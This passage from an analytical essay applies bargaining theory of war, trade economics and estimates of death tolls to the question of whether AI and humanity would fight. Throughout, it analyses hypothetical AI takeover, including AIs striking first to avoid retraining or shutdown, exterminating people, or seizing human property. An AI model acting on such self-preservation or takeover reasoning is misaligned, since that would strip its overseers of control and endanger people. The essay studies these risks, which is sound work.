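Guesses like these are not very stable. An earlier comment under Soares's post, apparently also by Greenblatt, gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover. The commenter later cut this to 20%.

John Clark Levin thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and cases in which a tiny number survive as if in a zoo. These figures do not assume a takeover. If there is one, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

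Levin's 89% makes sense if a takeover happens only in the two deadlier cases, which together have a probability of 37%, and if the middle case kills half of humanity on average. The expected death toll from a takeover is then (29 + 4) / 37, or 89% of humanity. On this reading, he and Greenblatt disagree mainly about whether AIs could seize all power and still leave most people alive. Greenblatt thinks this is quite possible, while Levin's figures imply that it has almost no chance of happening.

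Levin's main reason is that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back desperately, and would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also considers it unlikely that an AI would care about people just enough to spare some of them but too little to mind killing billions by accident. Finally, he argues that defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and deaths then rise steeply. He compares this with air accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

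The point about collapse is good, but the air crash comparison is weaker. Passengers share one cabin, whereas people live on every continent, so a disaster that kills everyone in one country may leave many alive in another. The claim about resistance depends on how much more powerful the AI is than people. If people could interfere with its factories, it would have a reason to kill them, but if they had no chance of interfering, their resistance would give it no such reason.

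Levin also objects that a misaligned AI might not be rational enough to weigh galaxies against a month's delay, an objection that affects every calculation in this debate. When present systems defy people, he says, it is usually because they have lapsed into something like delusion or a malicious character. An AI like that might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. If he is right, it matters much less how little an AI would gain by removing humanity.

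### Would weaker AIs kill more people?

Christiano and Greenblatt both think that a weaker AI might kill more people while taking over than a stronger one would. A very powerful AI could make sure of victory without much violence, but one barely strong enough to win might have its best chance if it killed most people. Christiano imagines a weak AI threatening people to make them back down, and then carrying out those threats. It might also have no reliable way to stop people from being a threat except to kill them.

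Greenblatt adds that an AI that had gained much, but not all, of the power might go on to exterminate most of the remaining people, because they would still slightly threaten its position. Failed attempts to take power could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it would be that one of them had something to gain from, say, a pandemic. But an AI that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to limit the death toll.

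This is the best support for the comparable-power argument to come from people who worry about AI. It fits the earlier point that an AI has most reason to act against people while they might still control it.

However, the claim covers only deaths during a takeover. In Greenblatt's estimates, industrial expansion is three times as likely as the takeover itself to cause extinction, and that danger depends on AIs having so much power that nobody can stop them building. A weak AI that won would grow stronger and build its factories, so anyone who had survived the war would then face this danger too.

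A stronger AI is also more likely to succeed. Suppose that a weaker AI's takeover attempt has a one in five chance of success, and kills half of humanity if it succeeds and a fifth if it fails. A far stronger AI always succeeds, and its takeover kills only 5% of people. After either AI wins, industry kills 30% of the survivors on average. With these invented figures, the average total death toll is similar, at 29% of humanity for the weaker AI and about 34% for the stronger one, even though the stronger AI's takeover is far less bloody. But people have a four in five chance of keeping control of their future against the weaker AI, and no chance against the stronger one.

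## Are humans and AI more likely to fight when evenly matched?

Even if a weaker AI would kill more people while taking over than a stronger one would, we can infer little from that about whether a war would start. The comparable-power argument assumes that rivals of similar strength tend to fight. Political scientists have studied for decades whether this is true of states, and their work supports only part of the assumption.

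### Why rivals usually make a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or money the war ends in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. An explanation of war between rational leaders has to show why they did not find an agreement that both preferred. It is not enough to show that each expected to gain by fighting, or that no world government was there to stop them.

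Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

The same reasoning applies to AI and humanity. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war, and let *a* and *h* be what the war would cost the AI and humans, as shares of the prize. War is worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans. If the AI gets a share *x* and humans get the rest, both prefer this to war whenever

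*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*.

The divisions that satisfy this condition make up the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *h*, which does not depend on *p*, so when the AI becomes more likely to win, the range moves in its favour without getting narrower. Two equals therefore have as much room for a deal as a strong party and a weak one, if the combined losses from war are the same.

Fearon assumes that the two sides do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. He does not think indivisible prizes explain many wars, since rivals can usually pay each other or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further, arguing that even two princes who want the same throne could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war and none of the damage. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

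Rational rivals go to war for one of two reasons. They may disagree about who would win and have no honest way to settle the question. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

### A war caused by a fast shift in power

A commitment problem can arise simply because one side is getting stronger. Suppose that humans and an AI both want resources worth 1 unit in every period. A war costs each side 0.1 in that period and every later one, and the winner takes all the resources from then on. Both sides count the next period 0.9 as much as the present one, so one unit in every period, for ever, is worth

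1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

If the AI's chance of winning stays at 0.5, war is worth 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4 to each side, the same as a steady income of 0.4. Neither side gains by fighting under any lasting split that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6.

Now suppose both sides know that the AI's chance of winning will jump to 0.9 in the next period and stay there. From then on, the AI could get 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 2 for humans, which is worth 1.8 today. Even if the AI lets them have everything in the present period, peace is worth at most 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to them. War now is worth 4 to them, so they attack. An equal split forever would be worth 5 to each side, but the AI cannot commit to one.

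If the AI's chance of winning will rise only to 0.55, it could later get 4.5 by fighting. Humans could then keep up to 5.5, worth 4.95 today, so peace can be worth as much as 5.95 to them, and they have no need to fight. The two sides start out evenly matched in both cases, so the size of the jump in the AI's chance causes the war. The table gives other cases.

| AI's chance of winning now | AI's chance next period | Value to humans of war now | Most that peace can be worth to them | Result |
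|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | Peace is possible |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 4 | 5.95 | Peace is possible |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | 2.8 | Humans attack |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 8 | 6.4 | Humans attack |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Peace is possible |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | Peace is possible |

Humans have a reason to attack an AI that has only a 10% chance of winning a war if it is about to become their equal. At that stage, the "war" might involve little more than shutting down some data centres. Humans have no such reason when the AI's chance is about to rise from 75% to 100%, because they already have too little to gain from fighting. In this example, no further increase would make humans attack once the AI's chance is above about 71%. The danger of this kind of war is therefore greatest before the AI becomes humans' equal and around the time it does.

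This kind of war is a preventive war, in which a declining power attacks before its rival can overtake it. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not fear a later attack.

The speed of the change matters because humans can accept a small loss of bargaining power in return for good terms now. If the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight steps of 0.05, a peaceful deal is available at each step. Powell gives a general rule that war follows when the rising side's power grows by more in one period than the amount peace saves. Peace saves 0.2 a period in this example, so if both sides are very patient, a jump of more than 0.2 in the AI's chance of winning is enough to start a war.

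The table also assumes that humans get the best terms the AI could be made to accept. In Fearon's version, the rising side names its terms and the other side can only accept them or fight. Preventive war is then rational if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances before and after the shift, δ is the weight on the next period, and *c* is the total cost of war to the declining side. Here δ is 0.9 and *c* is 10 × 0.1 = 1. Starting from 0.5, a rise to 0.57 is enough to cause war, whereas on the more generous terms it would take a rise to 0.77. An AI that drove a hard bargain would therefore make a preventive attack much more likely.

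The First World War is a partial example. German leaders accepted a serious risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, though he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. He also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

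Jumps as large as the one in our example have few precedents. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts between states as "exceedingly rare". AI could be an exception if takeoff is fast.

States might also fight one another over AI before any AI is a match for humanity. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney considers it more likely than not that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then break any earlier promise, so its rivals would have a reason to attack first. A commenter who had studied the question put the chance of such an advantage below 10%, because a country would find it very hard to disable all of its rivals' nuclear weapons. Another commenter expected governments to see advanced AI as a commercial product for some time, and to notice its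 military uses only gradually. If they are right, few governments would feel threatened enough to start a war over AI.

A rising power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did. An AI that foresaw an attack might likewise accept a limit on how many computers it ran on, if people could check that it complied.

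### Surprise attacks and the cost of standing guard

Two gunslingers may each prefer peace to a gunfight, and still each prefer to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later, but a gunslinger who kills the other avoids that punishment.

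Suppose that an AI has a 0.65 chance of winning a war if it strikes first and a 0.35 chance if humans do. If war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake, the AI will hold back only if it gets a share of at least 0.55, and so will humans. Those shares add up to more than 1, so no division is stable. In general, no agreement will hold if the difference between the AI's chances of winning when it strikes first and when it strikes second is greater than the combined damage to the two sides.

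Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage this large has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the benefits of attacking first, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had earlier lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that a smaller first-strike advantage leaves less room for agreement, which makes other problems more dangerous.

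The temptation to strike first depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. An AI that would win 99% of the time even if humans struck first can raise its chance of winning by at most one percentage point by striking first itself. Humans would gain almost nothing by attacking it.

Powell describes another cause of war that can arise even when the balance of power isn't changing. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but decide that fighting one war would cost less. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to keep up its deterrent indefinitely, the expense would drive it either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

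In our example, suppose each side has to spend 0.15 a period on defences to keep the other from attacking. Peace then leaves 0.7 to share. War is still worth 0.4 a period to each side, because the winner no longer needs to guard against the loser. The two sides would need at least 0.8 between them to accept peace, so no division of 0.7 can satisfy both.

This problem, too, should be worst for rivals of similar strength. A superintelligence might need very few resources to guard against us, as Shulman suggested when he imagined several superintelligent police for every person. It would then have less reason to get rid of us just to avoid having to watch us.

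### Would people and AI believe each other?

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to people and AI. The model's two conditions for peace are that the sides agree about who would win and that each can trust the other's promises. He argues that both conditions are unusually likely to fail between people and AI.

In our example, the two sides cannot reach a deal if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 0.2 above the humans' estimate of that chance. Goldstein gives many reasons why the AI's chance of winning would be hard to estimate. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into a probability of winning a war. People and AI have never fought a war, whereas hostile states have often fought each other. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons would do nothing to software.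 AI systems can also behave in surprising ways outside the conditions they were tested in, and may make decisions in billionths of a second.

Goldstein recognises that the two sides won't necessarily disagree about their chances of winning just because those chances are hard to estimate, since both might be unsure in the same way. But he expects AIs to analyse evidence differently from people, and he expects people to be overconfident because many doubt that AI could ever be more than an obedient tool. Each side would also have a reason to bluff, and bluffs may work better when nobody has reliable information to check them against.

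By Fearon's strict standard, perfectly rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate of their chances of winning, so they could disagree only if at least one of them had secrets. They might keep secrets to get better terms, or because a plan of attack would stop working if the other side knew about it. If they disagree because they analyse the same evidence differently, this standard counts that as a limit on rationality. This does little to weaken Goldstein's point, since Fearon himself suspects that such limits may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side refused to back down.

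Overconfidence on the weaker side can lead to war even when the sides are very unequal. If the AI's true chance of winning is 0.95 but people believe it is 0.3, they will reject any terms the AI would accept, and they will probably lose.

More information might not always help, either. Powell points out that Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made concession after concession. It went to war after it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Similarly, if tests showed beyond doubt that an AI was about to become far more powerful, people would have a stronger reason to attack at once.

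The commitment problem arises because AI keeps improving. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect its power to grow: developers get fairly predictable gains by using more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. A promise an AI makes today is therefore about how a much stronger system will behave later. People cannot easily check whether the promise is sincere, because developers train an AI without writing its plans and have little insight into how it will pursue its goals.

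Some agreements are hard to reach because they would shift power from one side to the other. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in any bargain over an AI's off-switch or its right to improve itself. He thinks there is no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

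That may be too pessimistic about self-improvement. Powell reports Fearon's later result that rivals can peacefully trade even sources of military power if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Humans could perhaps allow an AI to improve in small steps and get something in return for each. An off-switch is harder to divide, because a switch that controls half of an AI's computers is not much use if the other half can keep running without them.

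### Could a war stay limited?

Two enemies may both want to limit a war and still fail. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if its opponent is more likely than not to do the same, so each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other.

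The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people form such expectations around focal points, options that stand out to everyone. If several people can win a prize by all choosing the same positive number without talking to each other, most choose 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point, because each side can see when the other has crossed it.

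Focal points tend to work best when they apply to both sides. An army that spares enemy cities hopes that the enemy will spare its own. But Goldstein notes that AIs might have no cities, no territory, and no civilians. Some of the data centres they run on are in human cities, so attacking them might mean killing many people. He fears that it would be hard to keep a war between humans and AI from becoming total.

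Fearon is less worried about coordination problems. If both sides prefer the same outcome and only need to coordinate, he thinks they could usually do so by talking. An AI that knew human languages could propose rules. But it would have no civilians, so people would have less to threaten in return if it attacked theirs.

Goldstein suggests several ways to make peace more likely. People could publish a "price list" that artificially paired each human city with a group of AI computers. They could give AIs a country of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, to give both sides a border to respect. They could also limit how fast AI improves, and give AI systems a stake in peace through trade and legal rights.

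The limit on improvement seems the most promising of these, because it deals directly with the shift in power. An AI country could add to that shift. Computers in Antarctica would be harder for humans to reach or switch off, so the AI would become stronger as soon as it moved there. By Goldstein's own reasoning, a concession that strengthens one side like this is hard to agree on safely.

### Why does Goldstein leave out superintelligence?

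Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. He says that much weaker systems would pose little risk, and that models of strategic conflict would be uninteresting for much stronger ones because such models "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". The greater the difference in power, the less the stronger side loses by fighting.

Goldstein is choosing a subject for his paper here. He does not claim that a superintelligence would be safe, so this does not support the comparable-power argument.

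The bargaining model also still applies when the gap is wide. The largest share that humans can keep in peace is 1 − *p* + *a*, where *p* is the AI's chance of winning a war and *a* is its losses from fighting. If *p* is 0.99 and *a* is only 0.01, humans can keep at most 0.02. If they need 0.05 to feed themselves, they would starve even without a war, and humanity could die out.

A wide gap in power would be good for us in one case, which is if the superintelligence wanted almost nothing we have. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize, so a party that sees little to gain from winning has a high cost even if fighting would hardly hurt it. For such an AI, *a* might be 1 or more, and humans could keep everything even if the AI was sure to win. The comparable-power argument therefore again depends on the claim that a far superior AI would not want our resources.

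That claim weakens the best explanation of why AI and humans would fight when evenly matched. In our example, humans attack because they expect poor terms once the AI is stronger. If they expected it to lose interest in their resources after the jump, they could expect to keep them all, so peace could be worth nearly 10 and they would have no reason to start a preventive war. A defender of the comparable-power argument could reply that people might attack because they failed to foresee the AI's loss of interest, or that the AI might strike first to avoid being switched off. Both are possible, but in the first case the danger would come from people who did not believe the comparable-power argument.

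### What does the history of wars between states show?

Two well-known theories make opposite predictions about war between equally powerful states. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, a teaching text, many realists think equal power favours peace because no state can force its will on the others. Power-transition theory instead treats international relations as a hierarchy. It predicts war when a challenger becomes roughly as strong as the leading state, and peace while the leader is well ahead.

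The statistics mostly favour power-transition theory's claim that war is more likely when rival sides are about equal. Kim, a political scientist, found strong support for this claim in data on the great powers from 1648 to 1815, counting the support that each side could expect from allies. *Dangerous Dyads*, a 1992 study of all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, found that war was generally more likely between states of similar power.

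But when *Dangerous Dyads* considered six conditions together, the absence of an overwhelming advantage ranked only fifth in importance. A shared border mattered most, followed by the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy, and of democracy. Neighbours have more to quarrel over and can reach each other more easily. AI and humans would share the same planet and, at least at first, the same power grids, so they would be close neighbours however unequal they were.

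The effect of inequality is also easy to confuse with the effect of size. *Gravitating toward War*, a 2008 study, argues that most research on the subject doesn't properly account for how large and powerful states are. Powerful states have more reasons and more means to get into conflicts. The study found that unequal pairs of states do appear less prone to conflict, but that power itself raises the risk.

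When one of two equal states grows stronger, its power and the inequality between them both increase, and these changes can have opposite effects on the risk of conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling a state's power makes conflict 50% more likely, and that doubling the ratio between two states' power makes it 20% less likely. If one state becomes four times as strong, the risk changes by a factor of 1.5² × 0.8² = 1.44, so conflict becomes 44% more likely even though the states are less equal. A growing AI would likewise become more powerful as well as more unequal to us, so we can't infer from a peaceful record among unequal states that its growth would make conflict less likely.

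Even the most unequal states in these records are much closer in power than humans and ants are. The data are therefore better evidence about an AI a few times stronger than humanity than about one a million times stronger.

### Peace on the stronger side's terms

War statistics also leave out what weak states give up to avoid war. In the autumn of 1939, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet military bases without a fight. The Soviet Union annexed all three the next year, and they did not regain their independence until 1991. Finland refused Stalin's demands, fought a costly war against a far larger enemy, and lost territory but stayed independent. A count of wars would include Finland's but leave out the Baltic states, although they lost much more.

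The bargaining model partly supports the comparable-power argument. Surprise attacks, expensive defences and preventive wars are more of a danger when each side could plausibly beat the other, or soon could. If the AI is already far ahead and both sides know it, they have less reason to fight.

But having less reason to fight does not make humans safe. In the worked example, war with an equally powerful AI is worth 4 to humans, while peace with an AI that would win nine times in ten is worth at most 2. Even if the AI's power grows slowly enough to avoid war altogether, humans end up with no more than a fifth of the resources.

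The comparison treats people as indifferent to risk. The 4 is the average of equal chances of 9 and −1, and losing might mean extinction, so many people would accept a certain 2 instead. Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction can therefore see a wide gap in power as an improvement, if the AI's terms leave people enough to live on. Someone who also cares whether humanity controls its future has much less reason to welcome it. Even the fifth depends on war continuing to do the AI damage worth a tenth of the prize. If that damage fell to a hundredth, the most that humans could keep would drop from 0.2 to 0.11 of the prize, even without a war.

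## Does trade protect the weaker side as the gap widens?

The philosopher David Hume thought that the strong owe justice only to those who can resist them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never do so. We would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, he wrote, but not justice. They could own nothing against our wishes, and we could not form a society with them, because society supposes "a degree of equality".

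On Hume's account, people respect one another's property because everyone gains if everyone does. Someone who can take things without risking anything of his own gains nothing from such a rule. If Hume is right, then contrary to the comparable-power argument, near-equality makes cooperation possible, and the weaker side loses its protection as the stronger side pulls ahead.

Hume also cited a real case, the European treatment of Indians in America. He wrote that the Europeans imagined they were superior enough to the Indians to ignore justice, and that they eventually stopped treating them humanely as well. So the weaker side could not rely on kindness either.

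John Rawls and David Gauthier both built on this passage. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) assumes that questions of justice arise among people similar enough in ability that none can dominate the rest. To keep the strong from setting the terms, Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would be strong or weak. Gauthier stayed closer to Hume in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives morality from the benefits that self-interested people get by cooperating. Those with nothing to offer fall outside this morality, and Gauthier accepted that this excludes animals and some disabled people.

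Many readers find that conclusion repugnant, which is a good reason to reject it as a guide to how we should behave. But it may be a good prediction of how an AI that did not care about people would behave.

A defender of the comparable-power argument can accept all of this and reply that Hume's creatures lose only what we want from them, and that a superintelligence would want nothing we have. If it did want something, our best hope might be that it would gain more by trading with us than by taking it.

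### How a weaker party can gain from trade

Suppose an AI's machines can make either 100 tools or 100 sacks of grain in a day, and a farmer can make either 1 tool or 10 sacks. The AI is better at both, but it gives up only 1 sack of grain for each tool it makes, while the farmer gives up 10. Both therefore gain if the farmer trades the AI 4 sacks for each tool. The table shows what each might have after ten days.

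| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 5 tools, 50 sacks | 10 tools, 60 sacks |
| AI | 500 tools, 500 sacks | 510 tools, 520 sacks |

Without trade, the farmer and the AI each divide the ten days equally between the two goods. With trade, the farmer grows 100 sacks and trades 40 of them for 10 tools. The AI makes 520 tools and 480 sacks before the exchange. The farmer has what economists call a comparative advantage in grain, because the farmer gives up fewer tools to grow a sack than the AI does.

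Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would cost her $500 in fees, so she is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. They think people could be useful to a far more capable AI in the same way. An AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could keep its computing power for finding primes.

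Trade protects people only if the AI is short of something that people do not use up. An AI would not be short of time, since it can copy itself and work in parallel. Salib and Goldstein expect the limit to be computer chips or energy. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, because they do not need AI chips to live. But a human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, so if a machine could do a person's daily work with 1 kilowatt-hour, an AI short of energy would lose by keeping that person alive.

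Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors and then be limited by chips instead. That is possible, but an AI with spare energy would have a reason to build more chips, until energy ran short again.

### What comparative advantage does not guarantee

An AI would not pay a person more for a job than it would lose by doing the job itself. Suppose a repair would take 10 hours of chip time, and the AI could use each hour to find 3 primes instead. It would then pay at most the equivalent of 30 primes for the repair. If the AI becomes ten times better at everything, the repair takes 1 hour, but it could find 30 primes in that hour, so the limit is unchanged. The limit falls to 3 if the AI becomes 100 times better at repairs and only ten times better at finding primes, and rises to 300 if those two figures are swapped.

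Salib and Goldstein say that a more powerful AI generally gains more by trading with people. By this calculation, that is true only if the AI improves faster at what it most wants to do than at the jobs it gives to people. An AI that had to pay for repairs would have a reason to get better at repairs.

The theory doesn't guarantee that the limit will be higher than the cost of food. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after farmers bought tractors, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. The farmer in our example can always refuse to trade and eat the grain, but someone who owns no land and has to buy food doesn't have that option.

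The example also assumes that the AI respects the farmer's ownership of the land. A tool is worth one sack to the AI, so its gain of 10 tools and 20 sacks is worth 30 sacks every ten days. If it could cover the farm with solar panels that produced energy worth 200 sacks every ten days, it would do better to evict the farmer, unless the eviction caused it very large losses. So even when a person has a comparative advantage, the AI may gain more by killing or displacing them than by trading with them.

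Being useful can even attract theft. Salib and Goldstein cite a history of Portugal in which the Inquisition pursued merchants of Jewish descent, many of them rich, and used their confiscated property to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there, and the country's trade suffered. Portugal as a whole would have gained by leaving the merchants alone, but the Inquisition kept what it took and did not bear most of the losses.

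### Why don't people trade with ants?

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we do not trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we could not take. Katja Grace thinks this is wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, dig tunnels, look for leaks, or keep other insects off crops, and we could not get most of these services by force. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 of sugar a day, much less than a human cleaner would cost.

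Grace thinks we do not trade with ants because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would give in return. For example, we cannot offer them honey to leave the kitchen before we put down poison. An AI could communicate with us, even if most of its ideas were beyond us. It could ask us to move out of the way, which might save our lives. But Grace also says that people might eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if we could talk to them.

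One critic replied that trade with ants would require more than communication. The ants would also have to keep their promises and be able to do some jobs reliably. Above all, we would have to be unable to make something that did those jobs with fewer resources. The critic thinks a superintelligence could always make something more efficient than a human worker. This may be true of a mature superintelligence, but an AI that is still short of robots could need people to do physical work for some time.

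Others pointed to animals we can partly communicate with. A dog that earns its trainer a fortune in films is rewarded with biscuits, and we breed dogs to behave as we want. Beekeepers replace the honey they take with cheap syrup and kill uncooperative queens. Human slaves could communicate fully with their owners, who still did not pay them a fair price. These cases suggest that a stronger party may use communication to give orders, and that the weaker party also needs some power to refuse.

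An employer also has less reason to hire a worker who might turn on it. If a person's work is worth 100 to an AI, but there is a 1% chance that the person will do 20,000 in damage, the AI can expect a net loss of 100 from hiring them. Guarding against sabotage could cost an AI more than people's work is worth well before machines could do all of that work.

### Can contracts replace a balance of power?

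Salib and Goldstein want the law to give AI the power to refuse, at least while AI is moderately powerful. They mean AI of roughly human ability, though it could be well above or below the human level. Such an AI would have some chance of escaping human control, but fighting would be risky for it. Under present law, the company that made the AI would own it. If the AI's goals differed from the company's, the company would want to retrain it or switch it off, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

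They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Either way, the AI does better by attacking. The same is true for humans, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would each get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Salib and Goldstein made up the numbers and say that only their order matters at this stage. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, but chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

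A treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack there would be no court to enforce it. A legal right not to be switched off might help, since an AI with less to fear has less reason to rebel. Suppose this right moves 1,500 from humans to the AI when humans exploit the AI and it obeys. Humans then get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, and the AI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting.

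But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, no such transfer works. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make the AI obey, which would leave them with less than 3,000. They would also be tempted to take the right away later.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, keep the time it earned, and sue if the buyer withheld it. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce. In the model, an exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but they can repeat it. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

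Some research on human conflict supports the idea that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, neither side had abilities far beyond the other's.

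The model is also more optimistic than it looks. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is not always true. If each exchange counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000,

which is less than 5,000 however long the trading lasts. For peace to be worth more than a surprise attack, the factor has to be above 0.9994. A lower factor need not mean that the AI is impatient. It could also reflect a small chance, at each exchange, that the AI will have no further use for people.

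The model also assumes that victory brings a single prize of 5,000, although an AI that had won could go on producing things without us. If it could earn 2 per period on its own, compared with 3 by trading, peace would be worth more than war only after 5,000 exchanges. If it could earn 3 on its own, peace would never be worth more. The benefit of trade therefore depends on how much better the AI does with people than without them, which is likely to shrink as its own robots improve.

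Even when both sides would gain more from peace than from war, each should attack if it expects the other to, as in Goldstein's game about limiting a war. Salib and Goldstein hope the law would give each side a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

They accept that cooperation would be impossible with an AI at the limit of power, because it would lose almost nothing by fighting and gain almost nothing by trading. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to be in this position. It would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked too fast for people to destroy their own resources in revenge. But an AI short of that limit would still be better off without us if it gained more by taking what we have than it lost by fighting and giving up trade.

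Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. An AI that could do these things might quickly become so strong that the incentives to cooperate broke down. Their plan depends partly on keeping AI from pulling far ahead of us, which suggests that trade alone would not protect us for long if it did.

### Would AIs prefer to compromise?

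Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, expects misaligned AIs to negotiate with people, mainly because both sides would lose more by fighting than by settling. He is not certain of this, and he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, assuming AI transforms the world this century.

One participant in an online debate about AI takeover similarly argued that, in a gradual transition, compromise would be the best option for AIs for a long time. Only an AI far more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including all other AIs, could take over without much risk. Weaker AIs could get rich by selling their work, so they would have no more reason to rob us than the billionaire Jeff Bezos has to rob a minimum-wage worker.

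AIs that owned property might also want to protect property rights. If a government seized the savings of everyone over 80, younger people would wonder whether they were next. Similarly, AIs that expected newer models to overtake them might object to seizing human property. People could then live on investments and pensions after their work had lost its value.

This is probably the best reason to think that an agreement could outlast our usefulness, because it relies on a balance of power among AIs rather than between people and AI. But people have a reason to protect the property of the old, since nearly everybody hopes to live past 80, and AIs have no similar reason to protect ours because none of them expects to become human. AIs could therefore agree to respect one another's property and take ours. Hume's example of the Europeans in America shows how this can happen, since many of them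 upheld property rights among themselves while taking land from the people already there. Another participant in the debate expected AIs to obey the law only until they could safely break it together.

One reply to Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum is that AI might negotiate, but people probably wouldn't like the result. As in the bargaining model, a selfish AI would offer us no more than it would lose by fighting, which might be very little. Some optimists answer that even 0.01% of what AI eventually controls could make everyone rich, because the universe is so large.

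But people would need to live on their share from the start. On Earth, 0.01% of the land is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Northern Ireland. Even if all eight billion of us lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, we would need about 6 million square kilometres, or 400 times as much. The same percentage could therefore leave people starving at first and very wealthy later.

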